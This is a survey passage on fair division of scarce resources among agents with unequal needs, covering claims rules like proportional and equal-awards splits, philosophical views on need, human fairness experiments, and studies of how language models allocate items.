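The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the last two measures using food. One person is 1,000 kilocalories short of an adequate diet, another is 500 short, and only 600 are available. Proportional division gives them 400 and 200, which leaves the first person 600 short and the second 300. That seems unfair to the needier person, and leaving each of them 450 short avoids this unfairness. But equalising shortfalls is harder to defend when people differ in how much a resource helps them. All of a treatment may go to patients so ill that it barely improves their condition, and none to people it would cure.

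When an hour does more good for one party than the other, the total again depends on how the hours are split. If an hour does twice as much good for B as for A, the total is largest when B gets all 100 hours. If it does twice as much for A, the total is largest when A gets the 40 it needs and B gets the other 60. This matches CEA only because 100 hours are enough to give A its 40 and B at least as many. With an estate of 60, maximising the total gives A 40 and B 20, whereas CEA gives them 30 each. The usual objection to maximising the total is that it keeps favouring whoever converts resources into met needs most efficiently, and ignores that the losers are separate people. Roger Crisp's weighted priority principle tries to correct for this by multiplying each gain by the size of the recipient's initial need. B's need is three times A's, so a gain for B counts three times as much as an equal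 gain for A, and B still gets everything unless an hour does at least three times as much good for A as for B.

When each extra hour brings less benefit than the last, an agent's first hours do the most good. Suppose each agent's benefit is the square root of the hours it receives, up to its need. Moving an hour from the agent with more to the agent with less then raises the total benefit until the smaller need is met. The best split is therefore the CEA split of 40 and 60, with a total of about 14.1, against 13.7 for the proportional split, 13.4 for the Talmud split and 12.6 for CEL. The same holds for any estate and any benefit function with diminishing returns, provided the two agents share that function. CEA then maximises both the total and the smallest benefit, which is probably the best argument for using it on needs.

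The weak point is the assumption that the value of an agent's next hour depends only on how many hours it already has. Suppose B's 120 hours are for three jobs just like A's. Diminishing benefit then applies to each job separately, so the total benefit is largest when all four jobs get 25 hours, which is the proportional split of 25 and 75. Or suppose each missing hour delays a result by an hour, and each further hour of delay does more harm than the last. The total harm is then lowest when both agents are missing the same number of hours, as under CEL. Each of the three rules therefore maximises total benefit under some form of diminishing returns, so choosing between them requires finding out which form the jobs have.

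The last function is a threshold, so an award below the need does no good. This is close to the view philosophers call *sufficiency*. According to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), sufficiency is about whether everyone has enough, and inequalities don't matter as long as they do. If A needs 40 hours, B needs 120 and only 100 are available, only A's job can be finished. CEA and the equal split give A enough hours, but the proportional, CEL and Talmud rules give neither party enough. Comparing the rules by how the worst-off party does doesn't help to choose between them, because B's benefit is zero under all of them.

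With 130 hours, the divider could finish B's job, but none of the four rules, including CEA, gives B the 120 hours it needs, however important the job is. Equal needs are harder still. If three agents need 40 hours each and share 100, any rule that treats equals equally gives them 33⅓ hours each, so no job gets finished, although there is enough time for two. Drawing lots to decide who goes first would give each agent the same chance and let two of them finish.

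### One job against three

Real workloads often consist of several jobs, so part of an award may be useful even when each job has a threshold. Suppose A has one 40-hour job, B has three, and an unfinished job is worth nothing.

| Rule | A | B | A's jobs finished | B's jobs finished | Hours wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 25 | 75 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| CEA | 40 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| CEL | 10 | 90 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
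| Talmud | 20 | 80 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Plain equal split | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

A hundred hours are enough to finish two of the four jobs, and every split except the proportional one does so. The proportional split is therefore the worst here, although it was the best for the same jobs under diminishing benefit.

The other splits differ in whose jobs they finish. CEA and the equal split complete one job for each owner. CEL and the Talmud rule complete two for B and none for A, which leaves each owner with one unfinished job. This is the same dispute between equal awards and equal losses, now measured in jobs instead of hours. A divider concerned with the worst-off owner would probably choose one job each. So would one who follows Nicole Hassoun's effectiveness principle, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives credit for the number of people helped as well as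 the amount of weighted need relieved. But it is hard to explain why the number of people helped should matter in itself if the divider has already considered everyone's claim properly.

*Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) studies the general version of this problem, in which agents own indivisible items that all draw on one limited resource. The price of fairness is how much a fairness requirement reduces total use of the resource. Here the price of serving both owners is zero, since one job each uses 80 hours and no other set of whole jobs uses more. If B's jobs took 50 hours each, two of them would use all 100 hours. One job for each owner would use 90, so serving both would reduce total use by 10%.

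When jobs have thresholds, proportional division sometimes lets agents finish more of them than CEA does. With 79 hours, CEA gives each agent 39.5 and neither finishes its job, while the proportional rule gives B about 59, which is enough for B to finish. The results vary erratically with the number of hours because none of these rules depends on the thresholds.

Letting the agents transfer hours they can't use would recover much of what the proportional split loses. After that split of 100 hours, A has 25 hours, too few to finish its only job, and B has 35 left over after finishing one job. B can finish a second job if A gives it 5 hours, or A can finish its job if B gives it 15. Either transfer brings the total to two finished jobs, but the agents still have to agree on which one to make.

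### Guaranteed minimums and baselines

If a certain amount is vital and the rest merely useful, an obvious approach is to guarantee the vital part and share the remainder by another rule. For example, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give everyone a fixed minimum L (or their whole claim, if smaller) and then divide what is left in proportion to unmet claims. They suggest reading L as a subsistence level, such as a minimum calorie intake. Someone who claims less than L can presumably meet the rest of the need in other ways.

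An older rule by Giménez-Gómez and Peris sets the minimum, L, at the smallest claim if the estate is large enough to give everyone that much. With two claimants this always gives the CEA split, so it is not a compromise, and with more claimants the minimum can change when the one with the smallest claim leaves. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing L from outside the claims problem. Still, one L for everyone suits food better than computing, because a guarantee of 20 hours is worth nothing to an agent whose job needs 40.

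*Baseline Rationing* (Hougaard, Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal, 2011) gives each claimant a *baseline* as well as a claim. The baseline may stand for a need, a right or past use. For example, a hospital department's baseline may be its planned level of activity, and its claim may be the services it actually delivered. The divider first assigns everyone their baseline, or their claim if that is lower. If some of the estate is left, a standard rule divides it according to the unmet parts of the claims. If these amounts add up to more than the estate, a standard rule divides the shortfall among the claimants.

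Suppose A's job needs at least 20 hours to give an acceptable result and B's needs 70, though A would like 40 and B would like 120. These baselines use 90 of the 100 hours available. Dividing the other 10 in proportion to their unmet claims of 20 and 50 gives A a total of about 22.9 hours and B about 77.1. Both results are then acceptable, whereas CEA would have given B 60 hours, which is below its minimum.

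The Talmud rule is the special case in which every baseline is half the claim and CEL is the standard rule. When claims are needs, it could be read as treating the first half of each claim as vital and the second half as not, though real jobs are unlikely to divide exactly in half.

Hougaard and colleagues show that their method preserves consistency and the property that nobody loses when the estate grows. It doesn't preserve equal treatment of equal claims, because two claimants who ask for the same amount may have different baselines. This seems right for needs, since a party that needs 120 hours is not in the same position as one that merely wants them.

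But baselines don't solve the threshold problem when the shortage is severe. If the estate fell to 60 hours, cutting the baselines of 20 and 70 in proportion would leave A with 13.3 and B with 46.7. Neither job would reach its minimum, even though 60 hours is more than enough for A's.

### Paying needs first

Several recent models make the need itself the guaranteed amount. *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs* (Arribillaga, Moreno-Ternero and Neme, 2026) models a joint venture whose members stand in a chain of command. Each brings in revenue and has a need. The lowest-ranked member keeps their need plus a fraction λ of any surplus and passes the rest up to the next member, who adds it to their own revenue and does the same. The member at the top keeps everything that remains. In one example, four members, listed from lowest to highest, bring in 21, 1,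 10 and 10 and need 1, 1, 5 and 5. With λ at one half, they receive 11, 6, 10 and 15. A different rule splits each member's own surplus equally among that member and everyone above, which gives 6, 6, 12.5 and 17.5.

Everyone's need is covered either way, but only because the venture earns 42 and its members need 12 in total. Arribillaga and colleagues also allow some members to earn less than they need, provided the group as a whole earns enough. Their model therefore doesn't cover two agents who need 160 hours in total and have 100.

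The definitions in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) have the same limit. The metamodel is a general scheme for writing fairness criteria that software can check. *Equality* means that all agents receive the same amount, and *equity* means that each receives at least what it needs. By these definitions, 50 and 50 is the only equal split of the GPU-hours, and no split is equitable. In any claims problem whose claims are needs, every split fails this pass-or-fail test of equity, so the test cannot rank the splits.

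Their scheme also allows graded measures, such as Jain's index, which network engineers use to score how evenly a resource is spread. The index is the square of the sum of the amounts, divided by the number of agents times the sum of their squares, and it equals 1 when all the amounts are the same. Someone has to decide which quantity should be even, because that choice changes which rule scores higher. When the index is applied to hours, CEA scores 0.96 and the proportional split 0.80. When it is applied to the fraction of need met, CEA scores 0.90 and the proportional split 1.

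A rule in *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) meets needs first and splits what remains equally. In a shortage, this can leave small claimants with little, because what remains is negative and splitting it equally means equal losses. Here, A would get 10 hours and B 90. *Proportional redistribution* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) includes this rule in a model that does cover shortages, where each party has an income and a need, and total income may be less than total need. One family of rules gives each party the average income plus w times the difference between its need and the average need. If A and B start with 50 hours each, A receives 50 − 40w hours. Setting w to 0 gives the equal split, 0.625 gives the proportional split and 1 gives equal losses.

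Martínez and Moreno-Ternero prove that only two rules satisfy a few axioms, sharing in proportion to need and no redistribution. Besides equal treatment, continuity and indifference to the unit of measurement, they require that applying the rule a second time change nothing. They also require that no group gain by reshuffling incomes and needs among its members. CEA fails this last requirement. If B's owner also ran two idle agents and spread its 120 hours of need evenly over all three, CEA would give the owner 75 hours instead of 60. The remaining axiom is that someone with no income and no need gets nothing. Without it, the whole family above is allowed again, even though an equal split would give such an agent a share and equal losses would leave it owing 20 hours.

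This is a serious argument for proportional sharing, particularly where one owner can run many agents. But the axioms concern hours and needs, not thresholds, so a rule can satisfy all of them and still leave every job unfinished.

### Comparing needs, and responsibility for them

All of this assumes that a divider can compare one party's need with another's. Sceptics doubt this because what people say they need varies with their way of life, and former luxuries, such as internet access, are now considered needs. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that needs are distinct from the things that satisfy them. Everyone needs protection from disease, for example, but the precautions differ between the Arctic and a place with mosquitoes. David Braybrooke also distinguishes *course-of-life* needs, which nearly everybody in a society has, from *adventitious*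 needs, which come with a particular project.

These replies justify a short list of human needs better than they justify a ranking of computing jobs, whose needs are nearly all adventitious. It is fairly easy to check that a job takes 40 hours, but much harder to say what finishing it is worth. A divider could trace the hours to the people they affect. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, argues that having a need for something means that the expected quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. On such a view, the needs of the people in the valley can support a flood forecast's claim, while an advertising experiment probably has little such support. The comparison between two ordinary commercial jobs may be too uncertain to use, but a divider can still consider needs when the differences are large, and can act on the fact that A can't use a 41st hour.

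The other objection is that a need may be the claimant's own doing. Suppose B needs 120 hours only because its owner never fixed wasteful code, and decent code would need 60. The needs would then add up to exactly 100 hours, so there would be no shortage. Luck egalitarians, who hold that justice should compensate people for bad luck but not for their choices, would say that A shouldn't have to give up anything. Elizabeth Anderson calls that position harsh because it abandons people who are badly hurt through their own negligence.

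Her charge has much less force when a company loses a batch job than when someone is denied medical care. It regains some force when the people who depend on the job didn't write the code, such as patients waiting for a scan to be analysed. A practical worry, separate from blame, is that owners have less reason to make their jobs efficient if dividers always give more to whoever needs more.

The baseline method offers a compromise if someone can estimate how many hours an efficient version of each job would take. If A's baseline is 40 hours and B's is 60, with B's other 60 treated as an ordinary claim, the baselines use up the estate, so A gets 40 hours and B gets 60. B's owner bears the shortfall caused by the waste. But if B's job has a threshold at 120 hours, the 60 hours achieve nothing, and a divider who cares about the patients may have to send them elsewhere or find B another 60 hours.

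## What people judge fair and what they settle for

A divider who can't choose a rule by argument alone might ask what the people affected would call fair. Since the late 1970s, researchers have studied this by asking respondents to divide things between imaginary people, having students arbitrate between real claimants, and letting others bargain for themselves. The results give a standard to compare models against and suggest what principals may want from an agent.

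### Needs, tastes and beliefs

For *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) added a question to the entrance examination of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Applicants had five minutes to pick the most just way of dividing 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith, who wanted the fruit only for its vitamin F. According to the doctors in the story, Jones's body got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. The two could not trade afterwards.

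Jones has no use for avocados, so only the grapefruit are in dispute. Of 163 respondents, 82% gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the other four plus all the avocados, so that each gets 800 milligrams of the vitamin. Giving Jones all the grapefruit would produce the highest total, but only 2% chose that.

Other groups answered variants of the story. In two, Smith's body got even less from the fruit. In the taste versions, Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith liked both equally but would pay only 50 cents in one version and 20 in the other. In the belief version, Jones and Smith believed that the fruits contained the amounts in the first story, but nobody knew the actual amounts. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division. A dash means Yaari and Bar-Hillel did not offer that option.

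| Version (Smith's figure; Jones's is always 100) | Respondents | Half of each fruit to both | Jones 2 grapefruit | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need, 50 mg | 163 | 8 | – | – | 0 | 82 | 8 | 2 |
| Need, 20 mg | 146 | 4 | – | 82 | 4 | 7 | – | 3 |
| Need, 9.1 mg | 52 | 17 | 38 | – | 27 | 6 | – | 12 |
| Taste, 50 cents | 122 | 9 | – | – | 4 | 28 | 24 | 35 |
| Taste, 20 cents | 102 | 12 | – | 6 | 7 | 28 | – | 47 |
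| Belief, 50 mg | 145 | 34 | – | – | 4 | 51 | 4 | 7 |

(Except in the column for equal halves, Smith gets the remaining grapefruit and all the avocados.)

When the vitamins Smith got from each fruit fell from 50 to 20 milligrams, Jones had to give up four more grapefruit to keep their vitamins equal, and 82% again chose equal vitamins. Most people therefore compensated Smith for absorbing fewer vitamins, but not for enjoying the fruit less. When the price he would pay fell from 50 to 20 cents, the share who gave Jones every grapefruit rose from 35% to 47%, and the share who equalised the two men's benefit fell from 28% to 6%.

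People were also willing to compensate for need only up to a point. At 9.1 milligrams, equalizing vitamins would leave Jones with two grapefruit. Only 38% chose that division, although it was still the most popular answer. This resembles the worry about giving all of a treatment to patients it barely helps.

People were more evenly split over whether beliefs should count. A third ignored them and gave each man half of each fruit, while half equalised the vitamins each man thought he was getting. In a related question, an estate was worth 1,000 dollars, but one heir was sure it was worth 1,200 and the other was sure it was worth 800. Of 62 respondents, 52% gave each heir 500, and 48% gave the first 600 and the second 400, so that each would believe he had received half.

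None of these is a claims problem, because Jones and Smith have no claims and always benefit from more vitamin. Follow-up work included problems with a single fruit, which are closer to claims problems. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) reports that most people divided the fruit in proportion to need. With only one fruit, this is the same as giving Jones and Smith equal vitamins. If Smith needs twice as many grapefruit as Jones for the same effect, he gets twice as many.

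But people consider more than the final benefits. In another version, Smith needed only vitamin G, which came from avocados, and Jones needed vitamin F from grapefruit plus a little G to absorb it. Yaari and Bar-Hillel set the numbers so that the two men could reach the same combinations of benefit as in the first question. This time only 37% chose 800 each, and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. The second division probably appealed to people because it now looks even-handed, giving Jones the grapefruit, which are useless to Smith, and splitting the avocados equally.

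The respondents were mostly Israelis aged 18 to 23 who had nothing at stake and picked from a short list, though economists gave very similar answers to several of the questions. A more important limit is that Smith can't help his metabolism, so the answers are weak evidence about whether B should get extra hours when its owner could have fixed the code.

### Arbitrators and real bankruptcies

Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, tested the rules on debts instead of needs, with real money. They had 109 students at a Norwegian business school work through 31 short rounds of tasks such as adding numbers and counting squares. Before each round, the students chose one of five fictional firms to work for, and if they met the target, they earned a claim of 15 kroner on that firm. A computer then bankrupted three of each student's firms and paired claimants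 of the same firm. The money left was 35%, 50% or 65% of what the firm owed the pair.

Each student also arbitrated, usually in four cases in which they had no claim. Arbitrators saw the two claims and the money left, and could split it however they liked. This removes self-interest and bargaining power, so their choices should reflect what they thought fair.

On average, the smaller claimant held 29.6% of the claims and received 33.1% of the money, which is nearly proportional, but individual decisions varied widely. The smaller claimant got nothing in 16% of them, half in 21.6% and everything in 3.5%. In 11.3%, somebody received more than their claim.

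Cappelen and colleagues used a *random utility model* to infer which rules lay behind such scattered choices. It assumes that each arbitrator has an ideal division in mind, either the proportional, CEL or CEA award, and tends to choose something close to it. If the ideal award to the smaller claimant is m and the estate is E, an award of y carries a penalty of (y − m)²/2E. The probability of choosing y is proportional to e^(−γ × penalty), where γ measures how precisely the arbitrator follows the ideal.

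Suppose the estate is 100 kroner and the claims are 40 and 120, so that an arbitrator who favors proportional division would ideally award 25 to the person claiming 40. The penalty for departing from this ideal is 0.125 for an award of 30 and 1.125 for an award of 40. With the median precision that Cappelen and colleagues estimated, the arbitrator is more than eight times as likely to choose 25 as 40. But precision varied enormously between arbitrators. For one who is a standard deviation below the median (on a logarithmic scale), 25 is only about 12% more likely than 40, so it is nearly impossible to tell which ideal that person has.

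The method then finds the mixture of ideals and precision that makes the observed decisions most probable. The best mixture had 85.4% of arbitrators following the proportional rule, 11.5% CEL and 3.1% CEA. Removing the proportional rule made the model fit much worse, but removing either of the others made little difference. Most arbitrators also said afterwards that they had thought about proportions.

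The 85% is an estimate of the share of people who held the proportional ideal, not the share of decisions that were proportional. It also depends on the list of ideals, which did not include the plain equal split. The model therefore counts an equal split between unequal claimants as a departure from the listed ideals, unless CEA prescribes it. Cappelen and colleagues say they found no sign of the Talmud rule in an early analysis, but the Talmud and proportional awards are identical when half the money is left, so only the cases with 35% and 65% left could have distinguished the two rules.

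This is still the strongest evidence that impartial people favour proportional division when the claims are earned debts. The arbitrators knew nothing about what the claimants needed, so the experiment doesn't show how needs would affect their decisions.

### Judging a split and bargaining over one

People who have to divide money with someone else may not reach the split they would recommend as outsiders. *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2004) compared the two splits. Its survey described two partners who had always shared a budget of 2,490 according to performance, but the budget had now shrunk to 2,050. Respondents said what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. One group read that the partners had previously received 1,640 and 850, and another read that they had received 1,980 and 510.

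Other participants bargained over the same amounts for real. A general knowledge quiz decided which of two players had the larger claim. The players then rolled dice, with a one in twelve chance that the claims would be paid in full. Otherwise the pair had 15 minutes to exchange offers and agree on how to divide 2,050 points, and got nothing if they failed.

| Share going to the larger claimant (%) | Claims 1,640 and 850 | Claims 1,980 and 510 |
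|---|---|---|
| CEL | 69.3 | 85.9 |
| Proportional | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| CEA | 58.5 | 75.1 |
| Plain equal split | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average judgement | 65.2 | 75.4 |
| Average agreement | 57.3 | 58.5 |

The average judgement was almost exactly proportional for the first pair of claims. For the second it was nearer to CEA, but this is misleading because 14 of the 29 individual answers were closest to the proportional rule and only seven were closest to CEA. When Gächter and Riedl described the rules to 60 more people and asked for a ranking, 46 put the proportional rule first.

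The agreements were much more equal, and they hardly changed when the claims became more unequal. Gächter and Riedl conclude that CEA predicts them best, and it does have the best average rank of the rules. But for the more unequal claims its lead is tiny, and 15 of the 22 agreements were closest to the equal split. The other pair of claims produced only nine agreements, four of them closest to CEA and three to the equal split.

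With claims of 1,980 and 510, the smaller claimant received about 850 points in the average agreement, well above the claim, which no admissible rule allows. The bargainers could agree to this because money beyond one's claim is still useful, unlike A's spare GPU-hours. For the same reason, the Nash solution here is the equal split rather than CEA. In a control experiment without claims, every pair that agreed split the money equally. The claims therefore moved the result 7 to 9 points away from equality, much less than one would expect from the judgements.

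Gächter and Riedl's main explanation for the gap is *focal points*, divisions that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to accept them. The proportional split stands out to an outsider. Once the two sides negotiate, their claims no longer entitle them to anything, and both lose everything if they don't agree. Their positions are therefore equal, which makes the equal split stand out too. An agreement between the two splits is a natural compromise. The tension between them grows as the claims become more unequal, which would explain why the agreements varied twice as much for the second pair of claims.

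Differences in bargainers' toughness probably also contribute, as does their tendency to find fair whatever benefits them. In a companion study of the same kind of bargaining, Gächter and Riedl found that the two sides' differing views of fairness strongly shaped the whole negotiation.

Some of the gap between the survey and laboratory results may come from weaker claims in the laboratory rather than from bargaining. The survey described claims that the partners had received for years, while the laboratory claims came from one quiz and were unlikely ever to be paid. Different people also took part in the survey and the laboratory sessions. Even so, an observer who sees two agents settle near an equal split shouldn't conclude that they, or their principals, think the split is fair.

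### Agreeing on a rule

In *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009) had 300 students choose between rules instead of amounts. The students played in groups of three, with claims of 49, 46 and 5 on an estate of 20.

| Rule | Claim 49 | Claim 46 | Claim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Proportional | 9.8 | 9.2 | 1 |
| CEL | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

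Three of the games let one player impose the rule that suited them best. The smallest claimant could impose constrained equal awards (CEA) in one, the middle claimant the proportional rule in another, and the largest claimant constrained equal losses (CEL) in the third. In each game, that rule decided at least 96% of the rounds. A designer can apparently get any of the three rules from the same population by changing the procedure.

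In the fourth game, nobody had such power. Each player named a rule. Those who named the most popular one received their award under it, and the others paid a small penalty. When a whole group settled on one rule, it was nearly always the proportional one. With a story about a failed bank, this happened in 55% of the first ten rounds and 89% of the last ten. When players saw only tables of payoffs, the figures were 28% and 66%.

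The proportional rule had an advantage here unrelated to fairness. Herrero and colleagues chose the numbers so that it was the best rule for the middle claimant and the second best for the other two, which means it would beat either rival by two votes to one. But the payoffs were the same with and without the story, so they can't explain the extra agreement under the story. The most likely explanation seems to be a shared sense of what is normal in a bankruptcy.

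A separate questionnaire asked 164 students to arbitrate the same problem under six stories. The table gives the percentage who chose each rule.

| The claimants' position | CEA | Proportional | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors in a failed bank | 6 | 89 | 5 |
| Shareholders in the bank | 6 | 68 | 26 |
| Charities the bank had promised to support | 12 | 46 | 42 |
| Creditors of someone who has died | 15 | 75 | 10 |
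| Sons whose father promised too much | 38 | 61 | 1 |
| Taxpayers with different incomes | 11 | 56 | 33 |

The proportional rule was the most popular choice in each of the six stories, and 90% of the students chose it more often than any other rule, but only 16% chose it in all six. Its support fell by almost half from the story about depositors to the one about charities, although the numbers in the two stories were identical. This fits Heilmann and Wintein's suggestion that the right rule depends on what the claims stand for.

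None of the stories was about an unmet need. The closest was the one about charities, whose promised amounts reflected their social importance. Herrero and colleagues also mention a survey on health care by Cuadras-Morató and colleagues, in which people acting as impartial judges slightly preferred CEL. Bar-Hillel's respondents divided in proportion to need. The survey results differ on which rule suits needs, but none favoured CEA, the rule that Heilmann and Wintein propose when survival is at stake, perhaps because none of the questions put anyone's survival in doubt.

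### Bargaining when people need different amounts

Experimenters can create a need by making a later opportunity depend on a minimum award. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, gave groups of three people 24 points to divide. Each person had a threshold that everyone could see. Those who received at least their threshold could earn more in a second stage, while the others kept their points but could earn nothing further.

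The person in the middle could negotiate with either of the other two, who couldn't contact each other. The first agreement between two people fixed the awards for all three, so two selfish people would leave the third with nothing.

| Threshold (an equal share is 8) | Met for the middle person's partner | Met for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 69% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% |
| 9 | 94% | 27% |
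| 12 | 89% | 25% |

People took outsiders' needs into account even when this was expensive. Giving an outsider 12 points cost the other two half of everything they had, and a quarter of them did it. But support fell sharply once the need exceeded an equal share. Kittel and colleagues think that high needs conflict with equality as well as with self-interest, and suspect that some people use equality as a respectable excuse for keeping more. (No threshold lay between 5 and 9, so the drop need not come exactly at 8.)

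The awards responded only weakly to need. In the groups whose members needed 1, 5 and 12 points, the person who needed 1 received 5.95 points on average and the person who needed 12 received 7.66. Dividing the points in proportion to need would have produced a far larger difference.

In nearly all groups the 24 points were enough to meet every threshold, so most were not claims problems. The exception was the combination of 5, 12 and 12, which adds up to 29. Kittel and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because there weren't enough points to meet all three thresholds. The gap between the highest and lowest award in those groups averaged 10.75 points, the widest of any combination. A gap this wide would be expected if people met one of the two large needs and gave the other person little, though an average gap can't prove that they did.

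The thresholds in this experiment were also public and known to be true. In *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (2024), the same three researchers repeated it with 384 people, half of whom could see only their own threshold. People could send only numbers, so nobody could explain a high need. Groups met 83.4% of the thresholds when these were public and 78.2% when they were private. Purely self-interested people would have met 66.7%.

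The whole difference came from people who needed more than an equal share. Making thresholds public raised their chance of getting enough by about 21 percentage points at a threshold of 9 and 34 points at 12. People with low needs tended to get less when others could see their thresholds, because the others gave them only what they needed. Groups stayed closer to equal shares when thresholds were private.

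In the GPU example, this suggests that B would gain from a trustworthy public record of how many hours its job takes, and that A might lose from one. But the experimenters guaranteed the thresholds, so a figure that B merely states would carry less weight, or at least should.

### What people expect of a model that divides for them

In all of these experiments, people divided things themselves. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied what changes when a person hands the decision to a language model. They showed 1,153 people in the UK every way of splitting 10 pounds in whole pounds between a decider and a recipient who has no say. Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, from −1 to 1, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the prevailing norm instead of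 a personal opinion.

The equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model acting for one chose it. But eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when a model chose them. Ratings fell by 0.20 points for the equal split and 0.21 for a gift of 4 pounds, but by little or nothing for the most generous gifts. Since even the highest-rated split lost points, part of the drop may reflect dislike of delegating the decision to a model.

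In a second experiment, with 1,505 people in the US, the recipient could refuse the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. Participants thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half if it came from a model than if it came from a person, but there was no clear difference for low offers. They also had no clear objection to a model refusing an offer on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be stingy when the other side has no say, or too generous with the money of the person it represents.

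These are ratings, and people may behave differently. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused low offers more often when they came from an AI rather than a person, and refused generous offers less often.

Neither experiment involved unequal claims or needs, so an equal split was the obvious norm. In the GPU example, if A's agent proposed 40 hours for A and 60 for B, the American participants might call the offer too generous because it gives B more than half. But A can't use more than 40 hours, so ratings of gifts of money can't show whether A's owner would object.

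## What language models choose as impartial dividers

Many experiments have used language models as impartial dividers, but most involve separate items that people value differently, or a treatment that only one patient can have. Very few include a resource that can be split as freely as the 100 GPU-hours, and none of the experiments below involves unequal claims on an estate.

### Criteria for dividing separate items

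Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate the usual criteria with three items and two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann and to Ben | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| item 1 | item 2 | 45 and 40 | envy-freeness |
| item 3 | item 1 | 35 and 35 | equitability |
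| item 1 | items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | maximin |
| items 1 and 3 | item 2 | 80 and 40 | highest total value |

An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's items more than their own. It is *equitable* if everyone gets the same value by their own estimate, or as close to it as the items allow. The *maximin* allocation makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could gain without someone else losing. Here, only the maximin and highest-total allocations are Pareto optimal.

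These criteria can conflict badly. The equitable allocation leaves both Ann and Ben worse off than the envy-free one.

### Writing a split and picking one from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. Each problem involved dividing three to six items and sometimes a little money. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest allocation, 100 times per problem, and compared the models' answers with those of human respondents. The figures describe these 2024 models, which are now several generations old.

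People often chose allocations that gave everyone equal value even when these met no other criterion, but the models almost never did. In one problem with a single perfectly equal allocation, 32.6% of people proposed it, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models' answers were more often Pareto optimal or envy-free, though only Claude produced envy-free allocations more often than people (51.1% against 43.8%). The models did not always choose the highest total, and like people, they sometimes left an item unassigned when giving it to anyone would have caused envy.

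Of the problems that include money, one comes closest to sharing a divisible resource. In it, three people share 5 units of money and three items, which they value as follows.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the item with their own number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the 5 units of money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, and 55.1% of human respondents did this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama never. But person 3 would still envy person 1, because item 1 is worth 50 to person 3. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes that envy. 12.7% of human respondents chose this, and Gemini was the only model that did, in 4% of its answers.

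Hosseini and Khanna wrote further problems in which a suitable division of the money would achieve equal value, no envy and the highest total at the same time. GPT-4o often found this division, and the other three models rarely did. When everyone valued the items identically, those three split the money equally, even though the items had left people with unequal amounts. This was the closest result in these experiments to a plain equal split, and it left in place the differences that the money could have evened out.

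The results changed when the models only had to pick the fairest allocation from a menu of four or five. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of the five. Gemini picked it less than 2% of the time and Llama less than 1%. The options on these menus were mostly the answers people had given most often. When Hosseini and Khanna wrote menus with much larger inequalities, GPT-4o and Claude still tended to pick the least unequal option.

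The most likely reason is that an equal allocation is hard to find, though easy to recognise. The models' explanations describe handing out items one at a time to whoever values them most, which often produces a high total or an allocation without envy, but equal values only by luck. The explanations also contain errors, such as wrong comparisons of numbers. The allocations that GPT-4o and Claude wrote are therefore poor evidence of what they would call fair. This can't fully explain the results for Gemini and Llama, which didn't choose the equal allocation even when it was shown to them.

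Other changes to the prompt had less consistent effects. A worked example made GPT-4o and Claude choose equal or maximin allocations more often, but only in some problems. When the models were told that they cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o minimised it in about 17% of its answers and the other models hardly ever did. Reordering the items or the people also changed the answers, although no fairness criterion would justify this.

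### Total value, envy and the word "fair"

Ten hand-made problems could be unrepresentative. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) generated thousands of problems at random, typically with five people and 15 items, and added 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide things. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a fair allocation and told them to give no reasoning.

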